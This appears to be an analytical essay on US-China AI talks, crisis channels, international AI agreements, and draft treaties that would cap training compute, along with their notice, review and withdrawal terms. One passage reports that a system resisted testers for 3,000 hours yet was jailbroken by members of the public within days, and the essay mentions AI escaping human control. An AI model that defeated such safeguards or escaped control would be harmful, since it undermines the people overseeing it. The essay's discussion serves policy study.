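Neither government has said publicly which office will answer the channel. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier run the dialogue, but they are badly placed to examine an AI agent's logs at short notice. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Sisson adds that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly, so the technical staff would also need a way to contact them.

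A government can't warn another about an AI incident that its own companies haven't reported to it. Triolo argues that the United States and China first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Present rules are poorly suited to this. A California law in force since January 2026 usually gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. Chinese rules on cyber incidents require some reports within an hour, but they cover damage to networks and data, not a model's behaviour in a test.

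**Protection of sensitive information.** To give a useful warning, one side might have to disclose which weakness an agent exploited, and this would show its rival how to exploit it too. The warning might also reveal how a company trains its models or how closely a government watches its networks. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect such information. They could limit the first message to what officials need to avoid a mistaken response, and leave the technical explanation for later.

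The omissions matter most in the case that most worries experts, when one government could mistake an intrusion by AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A telephone line alone would not solve this, because a government that had ordered the attack would also use it to deny responsibility.

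### A summit days after new chip controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, as CNA reported in *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Some of those companies had been renting computing power in South-East Asia to train their models. China threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump at the airport, breaking a precedent of nearly five decades, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

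Military contacts also continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same days as the summit. Another group, on crisis communications, had met in Washington at the start of the month. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

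The summit shows that one round of chip controls did not stop Xi from talking to Trump. He might have refused, since China has in the past cancelled military talks over an American visit to Taiwan. But one summit doesn't show whether talks between the two countries usually survive such disputes, because even if disputes derailed half of all summits, the other half would still go ahead. Xi also had another reason not to cancel, since he was hosting a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that week and a cancellation would have spoiled it.

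China's motives make it even harder to draw a conclusion about AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Beijing attributed the new controls to divisions within the American government and wanted to use its relationship with Trump to prevent further controls. If she was right, China kept the meeting because of the chip dispute. It might be less willing to keep a working session on AI, which offers fewer chances to change Trump's mind.

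The dispute has continued since the summit. On 30 November Washington warned American companies about the risks of operating in China, hours after Beijing restricted exports of some advanced robots. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* notes that the trade truce between the two countries is due to expire in January. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman attacked American restrictions on technology, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Trump and Xi still expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

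If the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue will be at risk, because officials have been preparing it through the trade consultations. Using this channel has advantages, since trade officials meet often and can bring senior attention to AI. But a government that walks out over tariffs would have to make a special effort to keep the AI talks going. China's foreign ministry has also tied the dialogue to the wider relationship. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), its spokesman called exchanges on AI integral to a constructive relationship with the United States. The language is friendly, but it also makes the dialogue an obvious thing to suspend if relations worsen.

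### Agreements among more states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members, and had not received them by late 2025.

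Once in force, the Council of Europe's convention on AI will be a binding treaty with a conference of the parties, which can discuss how the convention is working and recommend changes. The Council's secretary general convenes the conference when necessary, or when a majority of parties or the Council's committee of ministers asks, but the convention does not require yearly meetings. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Council's permanent staff support the work, so it does not depend on any one government. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

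The convention does little about the dangers that the United States and China are discussing. It excludes national defence, and the parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation. The United States signed under Biden, but Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unlikely to ratify the convention while he is president.

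In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and report annually on the evidence without recommending particular policies. All UN members can take part in the Dialogue. The founding resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China supports the UN as the main forum for AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

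That vote shows that the UN bodies can keep meeting without American consent, and UN staff can organise the meetings whoever is president. But the bodies cannot bind anyone, and the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, can ignore them. They could easily survive like Gray's "zombie" organisations, meeting often but having little effect.

The AI summits are less formal. They have survived changes of government, but their purpose has shifted. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted others in May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. Switzerland plans to host one in 2027. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. At Paris in 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, the United States and Britain declined to sign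 the final statement, while China signed it. The summits have no permanent staff, and each host picks the agenda, so the subject moved from safety at Bletchley to economic benefits in later years.

Smaller groups have formed too. An international network of government AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, brings together technical staff, but China was not among its first members. In November 2026 China and Australia agreed to start their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and use, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. They agreed to this at the eleventh yearly meeting of their prime ministers, which gives the new dialogue a more regular occasion than the American one.

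### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Legal form | Fixed dates | Permanent staff | Dependence on particular leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Weak: separate statements | Weak: next session only | None announced | High |
| US-China incident channel | Weak: separate statements | None: meant for use when needed | None announced | High |
| Understanding on military AI | Very weak: spoken only | None | None | Very high |
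| Council of Europe convention | Strong for states that ratify, once in force | Moderate: reports on a schedule, meetings on request | Strong | Low |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Moderate: UN resolution, no binding duties | Strong: yearly | Moderate: UN support | Low |
| AI summits | Weak: declarations | Moderate: about one a year | None | Moderate: the host decides |

The American-Chinese arrangements get the lowest grades, although they are the only ones designed for a crisis between the two leading AI powers. Their grades reflect the difficulty of the negotiations as well as the choice of design. The Council of Europe could write a binding text partly because it left out China and national defence.

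It is unusually clear that the present arrangements depend on two men, Trump and Xi. Bessent said he had started the US-China dialogue on AI at Trump's direction, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office. There is no treaty for his successor to leave, and no sessions are scheduled after the next one, so his successor could end the dialogue by not arranging another.

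### Should the talks stay informal?

MacCarthy and Schonander think informality is the right choice. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and compare their methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, such as cyber attacks and help with building biological weapons. Each side would adopt safeguards for its own reasons, not only in return for concessions, an approach they call "parallel", a word borrowed from the China scholar Matt Sheehan. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. The two sides might agree on red lines later, once they had rebuilt some trust.

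Talks that set no limits can fail in fewer ways than a treaty can. Neither side can accuse the other of a violation, and a new president has no bargain to denounce as unfair. The talks also need no Senate vote.

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper by the free-market American think tank R Street, welcomes talks and a crisis channel but opposes enforceable limits on AI. It argues that a state that keeps its promises will fall behind one that leaves the agreement or cheats. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty, which it claims Japan left in 1934 to begin unrestricted building. Japan only gave notice that year, and it began no new battleship until after the treaty's limits had ended. The paper's other example, the Soviet weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, is stronger, because that treaty had no inspections. R Street thinks AI has the same problem, since nobody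 can measure a model's capability as easily as a ship's tonnage. The people drafting AI treaties would need to work out whether inspectors could count something else, such as chips.

Others want more than an exchange of views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, has called for safety agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo does not expect arms control, but he has proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, model theft and military escalation by autonomous systems. With such red lines, each government would know what its rival would treat as an attack, which it cannot learn just from knowing how the rival tests models.

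Advocates of firmer terms can also point to the record so far. The Geneva talks were informal and took place once. The nuclear statement has lasted, but it required nothing that either government was unwilling to do anyway, so its survival is little evidence of whether informal promises could restrain anyone. Even so, these advocates do not expect firmer terms soon. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, and Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

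Much of this disagreement is about limits on AI itself, and the two governments could make their talks more regular without settling it. MacCarthy and Schonander already want regular meetings and suggest a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens. R Street supports crisis channels. Neither position rules out a written calendar, named duty officers or a standard first message. One drawback of writing these down is that a government could then publicly suspend them to make a point. But a government can already refuse to meet, and at present nobody can be sure that it has missed a meeting.

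## What would an AI treaty need in order to last?

Researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI itself, although the United States and China are not negotiating such limits. Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips, and the main drafts cap that number. These drafts differ on how long the cap should last, how quickly a state could leave and who could change the terms.

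### What the drafts provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. Its researchers have published two versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up a larger organisation to run a similar ban.

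Both versions have unlimited duration and a supreme-interests clause, and both require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During those months the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After it has left, other states may still sabotage or attack its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up equipment goes further than the earlier withdrawal clauses they readily found.

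The two versions differ most in who decides. In the paper, the governing council at first has only two members, the United States and China, and they must agree on every decision. An amendment takes effect for all parties once those two accept it. In the website draft, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority. A yearly conference of all the parties can revise the annexes on the council's recommendation.

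The website's *Article XIV* also requires at least a third of the parties to support considering an amendment to the main text, and all of them to accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it counts as accepted unless a party objects within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for technical changes, but it lets the parties vote after an objection. Article XIV does not, so one objection would be enough to stop an amendment. The paper has no 90-day rule.

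Finke proposes a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would work out when to loosen the limits, and a party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

| | MIRI, paper | MIRI, website | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2 more |
| Notice | 12 months, giving up chips | 12 months, giving up chips | 4 months |
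| Review | Every 3 years | Every 3 years, plus a yearly conference | Decision on new conditions within 5 years |
| Who can change technical limits | The US and China together | A majority of 15 council members | The parties, by agreement |

A third proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, sets dates for the whole process. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

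### When should the limits loosen?

A relaxation condition is a term in an agreement that loosens the agreement's limits once it is met. In an AI treaty, it might raise the cap on training in steps. Finke graded seven ways to handle the end of the limits and found that the easiest to check are often poor guides to whether AI has become safe. A fixed date is the clearest example, since everyone can see when it arrives but it may have nothing to do with the danger.

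Other conditions are easy to manipulate. The parties could loosen the limits after a period with few AI accidents or crimes, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. The parties could also require an AI system to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke cites a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without anyone defeating it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days.

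Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions, including years of success in AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The other conditions include an expert consensus on how to align superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. But they present these as possibilities for leaders to consider. Their articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions and would loosen the limits only when the United States and China agreed.

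Finke would postpone the choice of conditions for relaxing the limits on AI, much as the 1985 ozone convention committed its parties to research before they had agreed on any cuts. Unlike that convention, his treaty would impose limits immediately. The new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

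This arrangement has the same weakness as New START's expiry date. A government that wanted to end the limits could reject every proposal for five years and then refuse the extension. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, by contrast, the limits remain if the parties fail to agree.

An end date may also make the treaty's expiry more dangerous. Finke notes that companies expecting the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a rush. They might have many more chips by then. In Gan's illustrative model, computing power doubles every six months even while development is paused, so a five-year pause would end with 1,024 times as much. The model assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, which gives 32 times the research capacity.

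*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that such a surge is not always harmful. A laboratory that resumes with more chips passes through each dangerous level of capability faster, and spending less time there can outweigh the extra risk of waiting. This holds only if danger rises no more than in proportion to speed. If hurried developers make disproportionately more mistakes, a fast restart could add risk.

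### Why do the drafts differ on notice?

MIRI and Finke worry about different threats. Finke worries about a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice. MIRI worries about the state that leaves. If that state races towards superintelligence, others may follow, so the remaining members need time to make sure it can't do so.

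Finke's figure leaves no time for the members to notice the construction. If the outsider needs b months to build and a member takes d months to discover it, the notice period should be no longer than

b − d.

If an outsider took four months to build a data centre, and a treaty member discovered the project after one month and immediately gave four months' notice, the member would be free of the treaty one month after the data centre opened. But Finke also reports that the fastest planned build for a much larger, gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months. With that build time, the member would be free seven months before the outsider finished. He accepts that good monitoring of chips outside the treaty would allow a longer notice period.

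Members may not need to leave if they all see the outsider as a threat, because they can raise the cap together or cut off the outsider's supply of chips. A short notice period is most useful when one member sees a danger and the others refuse to act. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty is a poor precedent for having no exit, since Japan was free to end it and did so.

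MIRI's 12-month period has the opposite problem, because it depends on the departing state's cooperation. A small country that imports its chips might hand them over to avoid an attack. The United States or China would probably be leaving to use its chips, and would be unlikely to surrender them to a body its rival helps run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

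The draft leaves out some stronger options. The two governments could install switches that let each shut down the other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. These would work without the help of a state that leaves the treaty, but each government would have to give its rival the power to disable much of its AI industry, including during a war.

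Four months might be enough to deny the departing state a head start, because under both proposals companies would still have data centres running permitted AI systems and could probably restart large training runs within a few months. MIRI's proposal needs the longer period to allow time for dismantling equipment.

### How quickly would the terms go out of date?

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task a model can complete half the time. It expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled every seven months, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, recount. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. If it takes d months to double, after t months it has grown by a factor of

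2^(t/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in 4 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 512 | about 33,000 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 23 | 181 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, AI could do tasks 512 times as long by MIRI's first review conference, and about 33,000 times as long by the end of Finke's term.

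These figures are not forecasts. At that rate, models that can do 16-hour tasks today would, in five years, be able to do tasks that take a person about 250 years of full-time work. No test contains such a task, and the newest models are already close to the longest task length that METR's tests can measure reliably. Software task length is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

A treaty that capped training would also slow growth in the length of tasks AI can do. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, that growth is proportional to growth in the computing power used for research and training. If computing power grew half as fast, the doubling time for task length would rise from four months to eight, as in the second row of the table. They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply slower growth in computing power after about 2028. In that projection,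 AI reaches month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

This result depends on computing power being the main limit on AI progress. The analysis excludes the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research without many more chips, and part of the theory was tested on only two families of models. If AI can do much of the research itself, a cap on computing power would slow progress less than estimated.

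Better AI methods would also weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. The draft therefore bans some research on AI methods, but inspectors would have less to see in such research than in a data centre.

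The sum can suggest how often to hold reviews. If the parties want one before task length has grown more than k-fold, the interval should be at most

d × log₂(k).

To keep growth between reviews within eightfold, the parties would need a review every 12 months if the doubling time is four months, or every 24 months if it is eight. MIRI's three-year interval would stay within that limit only if the treaty lengthened the doubling time to a year. Yearly conferences would be safer at first, and the parties could hold them less often if progress slowed.

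Someone also has to be able to adjust the limits between conferences. In both MIRI versions, the director of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. If task length doubles every four months, it grows by only about 19 percent in that time. The change then needs the council's approval, so in the paper version either Washington or Beijing could end it.

A long notice period has little effect on the balance between members while they all obey the cap. It is riskier if an outsider is close behind, because at a rate of doubling every four months, the outsider could improve eightfold in a year while the departing member waited.

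Gan adds that the agreement itself may weaken over time. In his model, a state that secretly resumes development catches up with the paused frontier sooner as computing power grows, so its rival has less time to respond. With a follower six months behind, that time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Monitoring then has to become stricter, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to the parties.

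In Gan's example, the agreement stops being workable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Even 31.8 months is shorter than the wait for MIRI's first review. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits and on chips accumulating throughout the pause, so they are better evidence for making inspections cheaper and limiting new chips than for any particular date.

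### A hostile president in January 2029

Suppose the Senate approves a treaty along these lines, with the United States and China among its members, and it enters into force on 1 March 2028. On 20 January 2029, a president who campaigned against it takes office and immediately gives notice of withdrawal. This is a harsh test, since George W. Bush waited almost eleven months after taking office to give notice on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

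If the president gave notice on 20 January 2029, the United States could leave the treaty on 20 May 2029 under Finke's terms, or on 20 January 2030 under MIRI's. The supreme-interests clause would not prevent this. China could give notice on 21 January and leave one day after the United States. A ban on early exit like the Paris Agreement's would have kept the president from giving notice until March 2031.

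The notice period would mainly give the two countries time to bargain. If the president complained that China could cheat, China might offer stricter inspections at its own sites. It could offer little to a president who simply wanted American companies to build more powerful AI.

MIRI's dismantling rule could make the treaty collapse sooner. During 2029, American companies would have to give up or disable billions of dollars' worth of chips, with Chinese officials helping to oversee the work. A president elected to free those companies would almost certainly refuse. China could then treat the refusal as a material breach and suspend the treaty before the notice period ended, a reason it would not have under an ordinary notice period.

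The commission would depend heavily on its voting rule. In the version in MIRI's paper, the US president could instruct the American member of the council to block every challenge inspection and every change to the limits. The council's members, at first only the United States and China, also pay the regular budget, so withholding the American share could cripple the technical staff. The president could not dismiss the staff's director without China's agreement.

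In the website draft, a majority of the 15 members could order an inspection over American objections, and all parties would share the costs. The organisation would keep working in other countries, but it could not make the president open an American data centre.

A scheduled review would do little in a new American president's first year. The first review conference MIRI proposes would not take place until March 2031. If conferences were held yearly, the one in March 2029 would come only weeks after the inauguration, when many senior posts would still be empty, so the American delegation might only repeat campaign promises. Meeting in the autumn would give officials time to read the inspection reports and hear from allies. The effect might still be small, since review conferences on nuclear weapons have mostly revealed changes in American policy without preventing them.

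Domestic law could matter more. If Congress had written the cap on training into a statute, American companies would still have to obey it after the United States left the treaty. The president could decline to enforce it, but some companies might still comply because a later government could prosecute them. Congress could also keep paying for American monitoring. A law requiring the president to notify Congress before withdrawing would be weaker, as Open Skies showed. A lawsuit over the withdrawal might not end until after the United States had left.

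Joint exercises would probably have the least influence on the decision to leave. Many of the Americans who took part in a 2028 exercise would have left with the old administration. Career officials would remain, though, and their practice could keep an accident from becoming a crisis during the notice period, when each side would be watching for signs that the other had stopped complying early. New appointees could also rehearse the withdrawal in a private exercise. If they found that China would resume large training runs within weeks, they might advise the president to wait.

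By late September 2029 the treaty would be almost 19 months old, the age at which cooperation stops being worthwhile in Gan's example. Under a 12-month notice period, the two sides might stop cooperating about four months before the treaty ended. A president who feared a Chinese surge might still keep to the limits informally, as Ronald Reagan did with SALT II, but one confident of winning the race would have little reason to.

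Finke's fixed term would give a more patient president another way out. The president could reject every proposed relaxation condition and wait for the agreement to expire, without giving notice. The five years would end on 1 March 2033, about six weeks after that presidential term ends, so a more sympathetic successor would have those six weeks to agree on an extension.

### Is AI a suitable subject for arms control?

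Some critics think better terms would not help. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can help a lawyer and a hacker on the same day, with no visible change for an inspector to find. They also argue that chips, trained models, skilled engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the part containing this argument.

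The usual proposal for checking compliance with an AI treaty is that inspectors could count chips. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Ten thousand H100s use about 7 megawatts, and satellites can detect a data centre of that scale by its size and heat. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Inspectors would also need regular access to the chips to tell a banned training run from permitted use, because the technology for checking this remotely is still at an early stage.

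Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to American computing power. They concede that present controls leak, citing a smuggling case in Singapore and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would be a problem for a treaty too, but a treaty could at least give inspectors access inside China, which has no reason to help enforce export controls.

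James Lewis, who organised the American side of the 2011 cyber war games, makes a narrower objection in an article for CEPA, a think tank on European policy. Agreements on missile exports set thresholds for range and payload, but he thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set thresholds that would last. He would instead amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. The shrinking chip limit shows that his doubt about thresholds is well founded, but that is a reason to let the parties change them quickly. Amending the Biological Weapons Convention would also address only one danger from AI.

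Private companies hold most AI capability, whereas governments owned the missiles that earlier treaties limited. Dodge and Hochberg think that a single firm, Anthropic, can now produce tools for cyber attacks on a scale that states cannot match. A company could hide a training run from its own government, or pay for a campaign to end the treaty. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet, on paper, any condition for relaxing the treaty's limits, whether or not AI has become safe.

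Governments can still regulate companies under a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covers private factories, and MIRI's draft would require each country to punish banned research and protect employees who report it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves give an example of government power, a vaguely worded letter from the US Commerce Department that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from public release in June 2026.

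That letter shows what a willing government can do. If officials see a company as a source of growth or military strength, they may protect it instead. Chinese provinces under-reported air pollution in the 2010s to shield local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. In the 2029 scenario, the American president would side with the companies.

The most serious objection to an AI treaty is that one side will cheat. Dodge and Hochberg say China wants AI arms control because American courts would hold the United States to its promises while China ignored its own. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. China is also behind in some areas of AI, so if it cheated, a treaty that slowed every other country would help it catch up.

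The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument. But the Soviet Union stopped or explained several suspicious activities after the Standing Consultative Commission raised them, so the history is more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. American law also binds a president less firmly than they assume, as withdrawals from several treaties show.

MIRI proposes overlapping checks against cheating. The American and Chinese intelligence services would each receive all of the technical body's information, and a country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours. But in the paper version, both members of the council must approve a challenge inspection, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. A state relying on that version would have to trust its own intelligence services much more than the inspectors. The website draft avoids the veto by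 requiring only a majority.

Cheating also becomes harder to deter as the gap between the rivals narrows. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Negotiators might therefore get better terms while the gap is wide, although the leader would then have less reason to negotiate.

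Even a treaty that everyone obeys could be harmful. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. If the limits later proved unnecessary, either the United States or China could veto their removal. China might do so to keep American companies from pulling further ahead.

A fixed term protects against this, but it also makes it easier to lose a treaty that is still needed. Let p be the probability that the limits are still necessary when the parties fail to agree, L the loss from ending them too early, and C the cost of keeping them when they are no longer needed. The limits should continue by default if

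p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If p is 10 percent, L must be more than nine times C to justify unlimited duration. MIRI thinks L could be human extinction, in which case even a small p justifies it. A government that considers extinction far-fetched, or expects AI to cure diseases and make its economy much richer, would want the limits to expire unless the parties chose to renew them.
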